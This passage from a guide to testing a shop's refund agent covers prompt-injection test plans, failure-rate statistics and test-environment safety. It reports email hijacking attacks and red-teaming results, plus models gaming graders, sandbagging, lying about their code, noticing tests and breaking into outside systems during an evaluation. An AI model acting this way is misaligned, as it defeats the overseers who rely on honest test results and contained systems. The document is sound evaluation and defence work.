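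All of this concerns conventional software, where a link can lead from a requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it. R7 has such lines, and an engineer who has to change it would probably benefit much as the participants did. No particular lines fulfil R8, because its result depends on the model, the instructions, the filter and the order in which the harness puts them together. A link from R8 can only lead to the whole configuration, so it will help someone find the right test to repeat but won't help much in finding the cause of a failure.

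### Links and truth

A sceptic could object that a filled matrix doesn't prove that the threats have been addressed. It can list a requirement for every threat, a test for every requirement and a file for every test, even when the requirements are too weak, the tests are too easy and the files are wrong.

The objection is correct, and Rempel's results illustrate it. Across the eight comparisons, his program found thousands of missing links but no wrong ones. Because it checks only structure, it can detect that a project skipped a required step between two documents, but not that a link leads to a test of something else.

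Better record-keeping doesn't remove the problem either. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, a working paper by Brömme (2026), separates the claims that a record can support, including those about whether anyone has altered it, whether it existed at a certain time, where it came from and who approved it. A recurring limitation of the model is that it doesn't establish whether the content is valid in meaning. A signed and dated log for R8 can show that the testers haven't changed the results since Tuesday, but not that the hostile emails were any good as tests.

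The matrix makes weak points easy to find. A reviewer who doubts R8 can go straight to its wording, test and log, and argue about those. Without the matrix, the reviewer would need the first day just to find the right log.

This only works if somebody opens the files. The shop should have someone who didn't run the tests take a sample of the rows marked "met", including every row that protects money or addresses, and try to reach the same status from the evidence alone. OWASP's guide to the penetration testing standard suggests a similar check of the weaknesses that a platform reports, covering all of them if there are fewer than five and 80% of a larger set. It lists using the same operator for the check as a common mistake.

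Hard limits allow an even better check. The payments engineer can repeat the test on a copy of the system without the rule behind R7. If the test still passes, it was never testing R7 and doesn't support the "met" in that row.

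## The evaluation methodology

The evaluation methodology gives the details of the test listed for R8 in the compliance matrix. The testers write it before the first run so that the results can't influence their choice of rules. For example, after seeing one wrong refund in 300 attempts, a tester might dismiss the email that caused it as unrealistic.

The shop's first plan for R8 uses templates. Each template is one attack wording with blanks for the product, the order number and the amount.

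| Item | First plan for R8 |
|---|---|
| Claim | When an email contains hidden instructions to issue a refund, the agent issues a refund that is not owed in at most 1% of attempts |
| System under test | The complete refund agent, version 1.0, with the email filter and the refund tool's checks switched on |
| Tasks | 30 attack templates by a security tester and an employee who deals with refund fraud |
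| Test environment | A copy of the shop's systems with invented customers and a payment service that moves no money |
| Attacker | Has an order of their own, knows the refund policy, cannot see the agent's instructions, and has two days to prepare |
| Effort to draw out abilities | Testers improve the attacks on separate practice cases and leave the agent as it is |
| Scoring | A program compares the payment records with the correct refund for each email |
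| Runs | 10 per template, 300 in all |
| Statistics | One-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| Acceptance criterion | The upper bound is at most 1% |
| Invalid runs | Testers repeat a run only if the fault arose outside the agent and its tools |
| Deviations | The head of testing records each one with its date and reason |

Most of this is sensible, but 30 templates turn out to be far too few.

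### What guidance exists

NIST AI 800-2 is the closest thing to official instructions for such a plan. NIST's January 2026 announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the document as preliminary practices for evaluating language models and agent systems. The document is limited to automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program scores. Its three parts cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

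NIST AI 800-2 is an initial public draft. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026, and in July an international guide still built on the draft. A methodology that cites it should therefore identify it as a draft. The final version may also have a different number, since NIST's latest drafts belong to a new SP 2400 series. One of them, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers how much AI improves what people can do, rather than whether an agent pays the right refund.

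The July guide, *Best Practice*, is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. It covers the same steps for outside evaluators but excludes agent tests and adversarial tests, both of which R8 requires. For agents, it refers readers to other work, including an example protocol from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do.

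NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is broader. It sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments of AI systems, including agentic ones. The shop can borrow the structure of these guides, but it has to make most of the decisions in the table on its own.

### The claim and the system under test

The test for R8 can't support a claim in a report to the executive that the agent resists prompt injection, because it covers only attacks made by email to get money. An agent could pass and still obey a hidden instruction to send a customer's address to a stranger.

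Construct validity is the match between a test and the concept it is supposed to measure. NIST gives the example of claims about mathematical reasoning that are based on accuracy at answering maths problems. The shop can avoid most problems with construct validity by claiming only what its requirement states.

The system under test includes the model, its settings, the instructions, the harness, and the tools and their permissions. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published headline ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra of 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the alternative one, where maximum effort scored slightly lower. Both scores are correct, but quoting either without naming its harness could mislead a reader by 37 percentage points.

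The same thing can happen to the shop on a smaller scale. If the test harness cuts off long email threads and the released harness doesn't, an instruction hidden at the bottom of a thread will reach the model only after release.

The plan also has to state which safeguards are on during testing. R8 is a claim about the agent that customers will use, so its test needs the filter and the tool checks in place. A second series with the filter off would measure how well the agent resists attacks that get past the filter. If failures rise from none to 40 in 300, the shop is relying almost entirely on one filter. The testers should report the two series separately, because an average would not describe any version that people will use.

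### Why complete runs are necessary

Mirto and colleagues base their case for testing complete runs on five mismatches between the assumptions of simple component testing and the way agents behave. For the refund agent they look like this:

| Mismatch | Assumption in component testing | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | The same test gives the same result | One email leads to a refund in one run and to an employee in the next |
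| Decomposition | Tests of the parts and their connections support a claim about the whole | Both tools work, but the agent pays before it looks up the order |
| Specification | A requirement can state exact inputs and outputs | "Pass difficult cases to an employee" leaves open which cases are difficult |
| Environment | A stable copy can stand in for the real surroundings | Customers write back, carriers change parcel records and the database times out halfway through a case |
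| Temporal | A system that was correct before release stays correct | Case notes accumulate and the supplier replaces the model |

Some of these problems are older than agents. Testers of distributed software have long dealt with results that vary from run to run, and engineers of physical control systems know about stale data and delays. Mirto and colleagues acknowledge this, but they regard three problems as specific to agents or much worse in them: the range of possible actions is open-ended, ordinary language takes the place of a technical interface, and memory makes behaviour depend on history.

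Their classification sorts 262 papers by main subject: behaviour (105), safety (61), interaction between several agents (47), regulation (35), and whether evidence stays valid over time (14). Of the behaviour papers, 97 involve benchmarks. A builder will therefore find plenty of advice on scoring a task but very little on how soon a passed test goes out of date.

Only 40 of the 262 papers study systems whose memory lasts beyond a session, as the refund agent's case notes do, and only 41 include a person who supervises or takes part. There is therefore little research on the two features behind T4 (the false claim in a case note) and T8 (the overworked employee).

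These paper counts don't measure quality. One reviewer screened the records, and a single database supplied about half of them, so a different search might change the middle of the ranking. The gap between 105 and 14 is wide enough that it probably reflects a real shortage.

Component tests still come first because they take little effort to run. Running 300 hostile emails through an agent is pointless if its refund tool doesn't enforce the daily cap.

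### Tasks and test environment

The emails should come from several sources. Last year's mailbox, with personal details removed, shows how customers write. Employees who handle refunds can add the tricks they see, and published collections supply attacks that nobody at the shop would have thought of. A second person should check the correct refund for every email, because wrong answers in the test set can make a good agent fail or a bad one pass.

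The developers of the email filter mustn't see the test templates. If they do, they may produce a filter that recognises those 30 wordings and little else.

R8 also needs a second criterion alongside it, because an agent that never refunds anything, or that sends every email to an employee, would pass R8 perfectly. The test set should therefore include ordinary customers who are owed money, and the second criterion should measure how many of them get it without an employee's help.

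The test environment has to be safe without being unrealistically clean. An agent with a live mail account could write to real customers during a test. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) gives ten voluntary practices for managing incidents while agents are being trained and tested. They include preparing technical controls in advance, monitoring for unexpected activity, and checking containment before work resumes. The document is intended for organisations working with far more capable agents on long tasks, but the shop needs a modest version: a mailbox that can't send outside the company, separate credentials, and somebody who can stop a run.

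The copy should keep the real system's flaws, including slow responses. If its order database always responds immediately, no test will reveal T6, in which the refund tool times out and the shop refunds the customer twice.

### The attacker's knowledge and budget

A failure rate under attack is hard to interpret without a description of the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST draft (Hamin, 2026), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. These three categories work well as headings in a test plan. The shop's attacker wants money, can send emails and place orders, and has read the refund policy. If the agent's instructions leaked, the attacker would know more and the result for R8 might no longer hold.

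The attacker's budget is easy to leave out of an evaluation methodology, but one person who tries a few wordings in a morning is a weaker attacker than a team with a week and a program that rewrites failed attacks.

CAISI, the NIST centre now called CAISSI, stated the attacker's effort precisely when it tested the model GLM-5.2 for hijacking. It used four malicious tasks and reached the agent through emails, calendar events and documents. For each combination of task and route, it picked the one of 31 public attacks that worked best on a development set, then measured that attack's success rate on separate test scenarios.

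The best of 31 attacks owes some of its success to luck, so choosing it and measuring it on the same scenarios would inflate the result. Measuring it on a fresh set gives a fair estimate of what an attacker gains by practising first and then using the most successful attack. CAISI also ran a smaller test in which a program developed attacks over many rounds. The shop could copy the method of choosing and measuring on separate scenarios in a few days, although attackers who adapt to the shop's own defences remain a harder problem.

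### How hard to try

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, for instance with better prompts or tools. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. According to the International Network, evaluators can also overfit, tuning the setup so closely to the test that the score overstates the model's ability.

METR's protocol is mainly for finding out whether a model has dangerous autonomous abilities, so the serious mistake is to underestimate the model. METR's guidelines distinguish spurious failures from real ones. A badly formatted tool call is a spurious failure if the developer could easily fix it, and evaluators should fix it before concluding that the model can't do the task.

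The shop should count the same event differently, as a failure of the version under test, because a customer who is owed a refund doesn't get the money when the agent garbles the call. For ordinary cases, the shop should test the agent exactly as customers will use it. It should put extra effort into the attacks and into tests for behaviour such as T7, where the testers look for situations that make the agent more likely to split a refund.

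Evaluators can adjust the plan while they are still preparing. The International Network wants them to document what they changed in each round, why, and how the results changed. They then freeze the plan and begin the runs that count toward the results.

### Scoring, graders and cheating

R8 is simple to score because the payment records show what the agent paid. Other requirements are harder to score. For example, checking whether the agent recognised "these shoes aren't for me" as a withdrawal requires reading its reply, and another language model will do this because there are thousands of replies.

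The International Network recommends validating automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. The shop could have two employees grade 100 replies without seeing the model's grades, then compare their grades with the model's. The direction of the errors matters more than the overall agreement. A grader that misses one failure in five would measure a true failure rate of 1.25% as 1%.

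A result of zero failures needs a further check, because a broken scorer also reports zero. Before the counted runs, the testers should give the scorer 20 sets of payment records that contain deliberate wrong refunds and make sure it flags all of them.

Outcome scores also don't show how the agent reached its result. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes an audit in which a language model read complete transcripts, compared them with rules such as correct transaction amounts, and quoted the evidence for each violation. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the most common kind of violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund. This is among the published findings most relevant to the shop.

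NIST also found cheating in transcripts. Some models looked up answers to hacking exercises online, crashed servers instead of exploiting the intended weakness, or added code that worked only for the tests. NIST sorts such behaviour into solution contamination, where the agent finds the answer, and grader gaming, where the agent exploits a flaw in the scoring. To find cheating, NIST has three reviewer models read each transcript and combines their scores.

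NIST names internet access as a common cause of contamination, and the refund agent has none. It could still cheat by accident if the testers leave a column called "expected refund" in the copied order database, because the lookup tool would then return the answer to every case.

The evaluation plan has to state how to count runs in which the model cheats, because the choice can change the result considerably. In June 2026, METR reported three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted these runs, and didn't regard the figures as robust. A time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

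An agent's success rate depends on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose an agent completes 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if the evaluator drops those runs. For an ordinary refund test, the shop should count the cheating runs as failures and publish how many there were. It should repeat them only if the fault was a leak in the test environment, and only after closing the leak.

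### Success once or every time

When an evaluation repeats a test *k* times, passing can mean that the agent succeeds in at least one try or in all of them. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which is the threat model's formula for repeated attacks. The chance of success in every try is *p*ᵏ.

Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all of them do. If each try independently succeeds with probability *p* = 90%, five tries give a pass@*k* of 99.999% and a pass^*k* of 59%. The two are easy to confuse in a sales presentation. Pass@*k* suits work where a person can pick the best of several attempts, such as drafting code. A shop that wants to treat similar customers alike when they are owed refunds should look at pass^*k*, because each customer gets only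 one attempt.

The same goes for hostile emails, which the agent has to resist every time.

An average success rate can hide whether an agent fails on the same emails every time or at random. If testers run 100 ordinary emails five times each, two agents could both handle 80% of runs correctly. One always fails on the same 20 emails, so it gets the other 80 right every time. The other has a one-in-five chance of failing on any email in each run, so it gets only about 33 right all five times. The shop could fix the first problem by sending that kind of email to an employee, but this wouldn't work for the second agent because it can fail on any email.

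Princeton University researchers' main criticism of NIST AI 800-2 is that the draft treats the number of trials per task mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they use five per task. They also want evaluators to vary the wording of requests, record how severe each failure is, and check whether an agent can identify when it is likely to fail. Most agents in their tests couldn't, which is a problem for a shop that relies on its agent to pass difficult cases to an employee.

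They base this on 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while their combined measure of reliability barely improved. They call the findings preliminary, the newest models in the study are about a year old, and they also recommend their own set of measurements. But the argument for repeated runs doesn't depend on their findings, since the two agents above would look identical in a single run of each email.

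### The statistics for R8

Version 1.0 makes 2 wrong refunds in the 300 attempts, a rate of 0.67%. This meets the matrix's criterion of "at most 1% of attempts", but the shop can't tell from it whether the agent's true failure rate is also that low. An agent with a true failure rate of 1.5% would make 2 or fewer wrong refunds in 300 attempts about one time in six.

The plan therefore uses a one-sided 95% upper bound, which is the true failure rate at which this few failures or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. For 2 failures in 300 attempts the bound is about 2.1%, so version 1.0 hasn't met R8. The shop should also change the criterion in the matrix to match the plan, or the same result will pass under one document and fail under the other.

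The harness developer fixes the email filter, and version 1.1 has no failures in 300 attempts. The bound is now easy to calculate, because the chance of 300 clean attempts is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

This is just under 1%, and R8 appears to be met. The margin is very small, since meeting R8 requires at least 299 clean attempts.

The calculation assumes 300 independent attempts, but the shop has 30 templates with 10 runs each. If the filter catches a template once, it will probably catch it the next nine times too, so the later runs add less information than the first.

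*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of items in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar items. Ten runs of each of the shop's 30 templates would be fairly informative if the shop only cared about those templates. But R8 covers any email with hidden instructions, so the shop needs to estimate generalized accuracy, and for that the number of different templates matters more than the number of runs of each.

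A standard correction from survey statistics shrinks the sample to its effective size. It uses the correlation between runs of the same template, written ρ. At 0, two runs of one template are no more alike than runs of different templates. At 1, a template either always works or never does. With *n* attempts in groups of *m*:

effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) = 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 107

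Zero failures in 107 attempts gives an upper bound of about 2.8%. If the correlation is 0.2, then, the test doesn't show that version 1.1 meets R8. The value of 0.2 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Assumed correlation | Effective sample | Upper bound with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0.99% |
| 0.05 | 207 | 1.4% |
| 0.2 | 107 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

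The correction is also approximate. Under a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate, the bound is about 1.8% for a correlation of 0.2. It is debatable which figure is better, but both are above 1%.

The correlation cannot be estimated from a test with zero failures, because it shows up in how failures bunch together, for example when one template fails eight times and the other 29 never fail. Three hundred unrelated successes produce the same results sheet as 30 templates that each succeed ten times for the same reason.

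More advanced statistics won't help either, because a test without failures has no variation to analyze. Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which divide the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. This is useful when results do vary. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of their work, gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a set of AI models averaged roughly 83%. On one task, the models were more consistent on each question, but their results varied more between questions.

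The shop could look for the correlation by switching off the filter, so that more attacks succeed, and checking whether the successes cluster. Whether the two failures of version 1.0 came from one template is also weak evidence. The shop can't determine the correlation in version 1.1 from either source, because the fix may have changed it.

A better solution is to write more templates. Running the existing 30 more times would be cheaper but can't work, because at a correlation of 0.2 the effective sample never exceeds 150 and the bound never falls below about 2%, however often the testers repeat them. With 84 templates run 10 times each, the effective sample is 300. With 300 different templates run once each, the shop no longer needs the correction for repeated runs. The templates have to be truly different, though, because 30 tricks rewritten in ten styles would still produce correlated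 results.

The plan should also allow for bad luck. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the rate R8 allows, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 independent attempts without a failure. The testers can allow one failure and keep the bound under 1% if they plan 473 attempts, or two failures if they plan 628. With 628 attempts, the same agent passes 39% of the time. The testers can't start with 300, see one failure and then decide to continue to 473, because that gives the agent two chances to pass.

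Retesting after each fix makes it more likely that an agent will pass by luck. An agent with a true rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-attempt test. If the developer makes five ineffective changes and the testers run the full test after each, the chance that at least one version passes is about 22%. The methodology should therefore require a record of every failed version. Each new version also needs fresh templates, since a fix made after reading the old ones may work only for them.

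### The code test for R7

This arithmetic does not apply to R7, the rule that refunds go only to the account that paid. The payment service follows fixed code, so repeating one call 300 times would reveal little that the first call did not.

The testers instead need one call for each case that the code might treat differently. These cases include every payment method, another customer's account, an empty destination, an order paid with two cards, and a second call after a timeout. Because of the exception in the matrix, they also need two calls that pay a closed account, one with an employee's approval and one without. That might come to 40 calls, and R7 fails if money reaches the wrong account in any of them.

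The list for R7 may omit a case that nobody thought of, so an engineer who didn't write it should compare it with the rules in the payment service's settings. If the payment company won't show those settings, the shop has less assurance and should say so in the evidence column.

### Invalid runs and changes to the plan

Some runs will go wrong for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as the test server losing power or the model supplier having an outage before the agent has read the email. The testers may repeat these runs, but they need to set the rule for what counts as an invalid run beforehand, since a failed run is much more likely to look invalid than a successful one. The person who applies the rule should see the error log but not the payment record.

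A timeout in the refund tool is not a reason to repeat a run, because timeouts happen in real life and the agent has to cope with them. If a hostile email crashes the harness before any payment, the attempt counts as a success for R8, and the report lists the crash as a separate problem.

Dropping runs without replacing them also weakens the result. If 12 of the 300 attempts are invalid, the remaining 288 clean ones give a bound of 1.03%, and the agent misses the criterion without having made a mistake, so the plan should include some spare emails. The report should state how many runs the testers excluded and what the failure rate would be if all of them had been failures, which in this example is 4%.

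Plans also change for good reasons, such as to correct a wrong answer in the key. The log should record what changed, why, who agreed, and whether that person had already seen any results. Replacing the 30 templates with 300 after the clean run of version 1.1 would also be a deviation, even though it makes the test harder to pass. The new templates would need a new set of runs, and the first result would stay in the file.

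## Why a passed test may prove less than it seems

Suppose the shop writes 300 different attack templates and runs each once, and version 1.1 of the refund agent never issues a refund that isn't owed. The upper bound is 0.99%, so the testers change the status of R8 to "met". Their report is correct, and the bound already allows for luck in the sample. But the result also depends on three assumptions that the formula doesn't cover: that thieves will send similar emails, that every template could have caught a failure, and that the agent will treat real customers the way it treated invented ones.

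In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit concerned with people losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the tested settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results vary for more reasons as testers move from a model to a system, and from one system to several agents. Neither gives figures, but other researchers have measured some of these effects.

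### Attacks that are too weak

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, measured how much a test result can depend on the quality of the attacks. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the experiment. The agent ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich. In each scenario, the agent was doing an ordinary task for a user when it came across data containing malicious instructions. It counted as hijacked if it completed the malicious task.

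The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The institute and its British counterpart then developed new attacks specifically for this model, using some of the tasks in a simulated office workspace, and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

A developer who stopped after the first measurement could have truthfully reported that the agent resisted almost nine in ten attacks. The new attacks also worked in simulations of travel booking, messaging and banking, so an attacker may not need to know much about the shop's own systems. The model is now old, and 81% is not an estimate for version 1.1. Still, the gap between the two measurements is a good reason to ask how hard the shop's testers tried.

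The institute also repeated attacks aimed at five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one try and 80% with 25. If each try had an independent 57% chance of success in every scenario, success within 25 tries would have been almost certain, so the attacks probably failed in some scenarios however often the testers tried. The average also combined tasks as different as an innocuous email and the theft of a user's files. For R8, the shop should record how much money each template was meant to obtain, because a failure rate counts a 5-euro loss the same as a 200-euro loss.

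About a year later, the centre helped to analyse a public competition in which people attacked agents and adapted to the defences they met. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

The competition shows that none of these models is immune, but it averaged roughly 19,000 attempts per model, and a model that failed only once in that many would easily meet R8. The models differed sharply in resistance, and the more capable ones weren't always more resistant. Attacks that beat a resistant model often worked on less resistant ones too, but not the reverse. A shop that borrows published attacks should therefore look for those that succeeded against the most resistant models.

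Gray Swan, the company that hosted the competition, now publishes its own comparisons of models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives the probability of compromise across 15 attacks as 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even Argon's 2.3% is more than twice the limit in R8, although Gray Swan tested the model without the shop's email filter or refund tool.

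The shop's file should therefore record who wrote the attacks, how long they had, and which version of the defences they practised against. If the testers practised on version 1.0, their attacks are adapted to a filter that the shop has since replaced. It also helps to log when the testers found each successful attack. If they were still finding new ones in the last hour of their two days, they needed more time.

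### Emails that test nothing

AgentDojo was a leading public framework, but the institute still had to fix several bugs in its standard scenarios before it could rely on them. The shop's new templates have had far fewer users, so they probably contain mistakes too.

If a test's copy of a mailbox cuts off the part of an email that contains the hostile instruction, the agent passes without having faced an attack. Nobody has a reason to complain about the pass, so the mistake may go unnoticed. Mistakes in the answer key are often found, because a developer complains when the agent fails for issuing the correct refund.

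R8's acceptance criterion requires at least 299 clean attempts, so the pass no longer holds if two of the 300 emails lack a working attack. If 30 lack one, the shop has only 270 valid attempts, and the upper bound rises to 1.1%.

Many audits start with the tasks that a system failed, because people suspect those tasks were unfair. Version 1.1 failed none, so that audit would have nothing to examine. The shop should instead check all 300 templates. A program can confirm from the logs that the hostile text reached the model's context or that the filter removed it. The report should then give the number of faulty templates and the upper bound recalculated without them.

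Published attacks are also a problem because the model may have been trained on them. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic recommends new and varied test data for this reason. The same article says that language models used as graders can overlook harmful content and favour longer answers and models from their own developer. R8 avoids these grading problems because a program compares the payments. The tests of the agent's replies do use a grading model, so the shop should choose one from a different developer than the agent's.

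### What a single email leaves out

Anthropic's post *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) gives advice on designing, running and reporting safety tests. When Anthropic calls a model safer than the previous one, it means that the model scored better on certain tests, so the claim is only as sound as those tests.

One gap it identifies is the choice of measure. A model that refuses every question about suicide will do well on a test that counts refusals, but it will fail people who need help. The shop has already guarded against a similar problem by measuring how many honest customers get their money.

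The other gap affects R8 directly. Ryan writes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, according to the post, a model can handle a first message well and respond badly by the fifth, because people get harmful information out of it by escalating gradually. R8 counts one hostile email as one attempt. It therefore doesn't test for a customer who sends four reasonable emails, each adding a little to a false story, or one who plants the story in a case note and returns a month later.

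The shop therefore needs another requirement for whole conversations. Anthropic has one model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, so the conversation can develop differently each time. As Kumari explains, a single inappropriate response fails the whole conversation. The shop could likewise fail any conversation that contains a wrong refund. A conversation of eight emails counts statistically as one attempt rather than eight, so running 300 attempts is rather expensive. Until the shop has run them, the matrix should list the new requirement as "not tested".

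### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists it among the limits of fixed test sets, which OpenAI combines with monitoring and adversarial audits. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that this ability grows with each generation of models. Stronger models more easily notice inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a certain behaviour. Even in a simulation based on real conversations, a tool response that doesn't fit can reveal the test.

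The measurements come from *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study that OpenAI had published a month earlier. It compared how six models acted in a safety test and in comparable real use. According to Infobae, the test examined whether an agent respects the warnings it comes across, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

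| Measure | Safety test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned a test | 57.0% to 83.7% | 4.6% to 23.5% |
| Success rate | 10.2 to 37.4 points lower than in real use | Higher for all six models |

The models behaved worse when they thought they were being watched, the opposite of what most people would expect. The reason seems to be what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting injected instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick.

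These figures alone could reflect some other difference between the runs, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the agent. Telling it that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective raised its performance substantially, and telling it the wrong one lowered its performance. This is good evidence that what the agent takes its objective to be affects its behaviour, at least in this test. However, the test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and the sample was small, with six models from one developer.

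The wrong guess in that study matters to the shop because R8 does test for injected instructions. A model that suspected such a test would be right, and it might be more careful than in ordinary use, in which case R8 would make the agent look safer than it is. Nobody has measured this effect for refunds, but the shop has no reason to assume that it is zero.

There is also some evidence that models behave better when they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line only reduced it from 57% to 53%.

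This result comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and its author calls it very tentative. It seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that merely mentioning an evaluation changes little. The added line may have had an effect because it also hinted at what the benchmark measured, or Fable 5.2 may differ from OpenAI's models.

The same post shows that reading transcripts can mislead someone checking results. Automated graders had marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, and the author at first suspected a bug in the graders because the model's explanations sounded honest. The explanations were false, since the numbers in the code differed from the ones the model had described.

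Evaluation awareness also makes good scores harder to interpret. UA.News reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of gaming the scoring in Gray Swan's comparison, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. But OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in this model than in GPT-6 Astra. The model may rarely cheat, or it may rarely cheat when a task looks like a test, and the score is consistent with both.

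Models could also deliberately do badly on tests, hiding dangerous abilities to improve their chances of release or reduce monitoring. Anthropic's 2026 risk report discusses this possibility, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, and also allows that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. Changing suppliers is unlikely to solve the problem, since Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

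The shop can start by removing clues that would make even a person suspicious, such as invented customers who all live on the same street, order numbers in perfect sequence and a payment service that replies "sandbox". The testers should then count the transcripts that mention a test and report those runs separately. If the agent mentioned a test in 200 of the 300 attempts, the other 100 are better evidence. With no failures in those 100, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%. Even this bound is optimistic if the agent sometimes notices a test without mentioning it.

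Better still, the shop could replay last year's closed cases through the agent and compare its decisions with those on the invented emails. If the agent refers 5% of real cases to an employee but 30% of invented ones, it is behaving differently on the test, whatever the reason.

None of this affects R7 or R9, because the payment service and the refund tool apply the same rules whether or not the model treats the situation as a test. This is one more reason to pair every failure rate with a hard limit.

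### Tests that reach the outside world

A test can also do damage while it runs. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Kumari reports that, according to OpenAI, the models had become focused on solving the evaluation and tried to get information about it. So the models treated the scoring as part of the problem, although the testers had separated it from the task.

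According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Anthropic mainly blamed its incidents on failures in its harness and operations. The test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, but the models had been told they were in an offline simulation.

The claim "the test machines are offline" belongs in a list of assumptions, with an owner and a check. Somebody would then have tried to open an outside website from a test machine before the first run. Without an owner, each company could believe that the other had dealt with it. The instruction to the models made things worse, because an agent that believes everything around it is simulated has less reason to hold back.

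The shop has a similar assumption that its test mailbox can't send email outside the company. The test customers are invented, but somebody may have copied real addresses into the database along with real orders. The entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry for A5 |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The test mailbox cannot send email outside the company |
| Owner | Harness developer |
| If it is wrong | Real customers receive replies about refunds they never asked for, possibly with someone else's details |
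| How to check it | Try to send a message to an outside account before each series of runs |

Ryan reports that Anthropic has since temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access, and that it monitors web-search tests in real time. Removing internet access from an agent that normally uses it means testing a different system. The refund agent doesn't browse, so the shop can cut its internet connection during tests without this problem.

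### The ten practices for incidents in testing

Most of the ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 translate into something a small team could do in an afternoon.

| Stage | Practice | A version for the shop's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Credentials that work only in the copied systems |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | A rehearsal in which someone stops a run halfway |
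| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | An alert for any message to an outside address |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Set off the alert on purpose, and keep its log where the agent can't write |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Keep every email and tool call, including rejected calls |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Stop all similar runs and revoke the credentials |
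| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Replay the incident to see whether the new control stops it |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Write to anyone who received a test email |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Make any report the law requires, for example about leaked personal data |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Publish a short account if other builders could make the same mistake |

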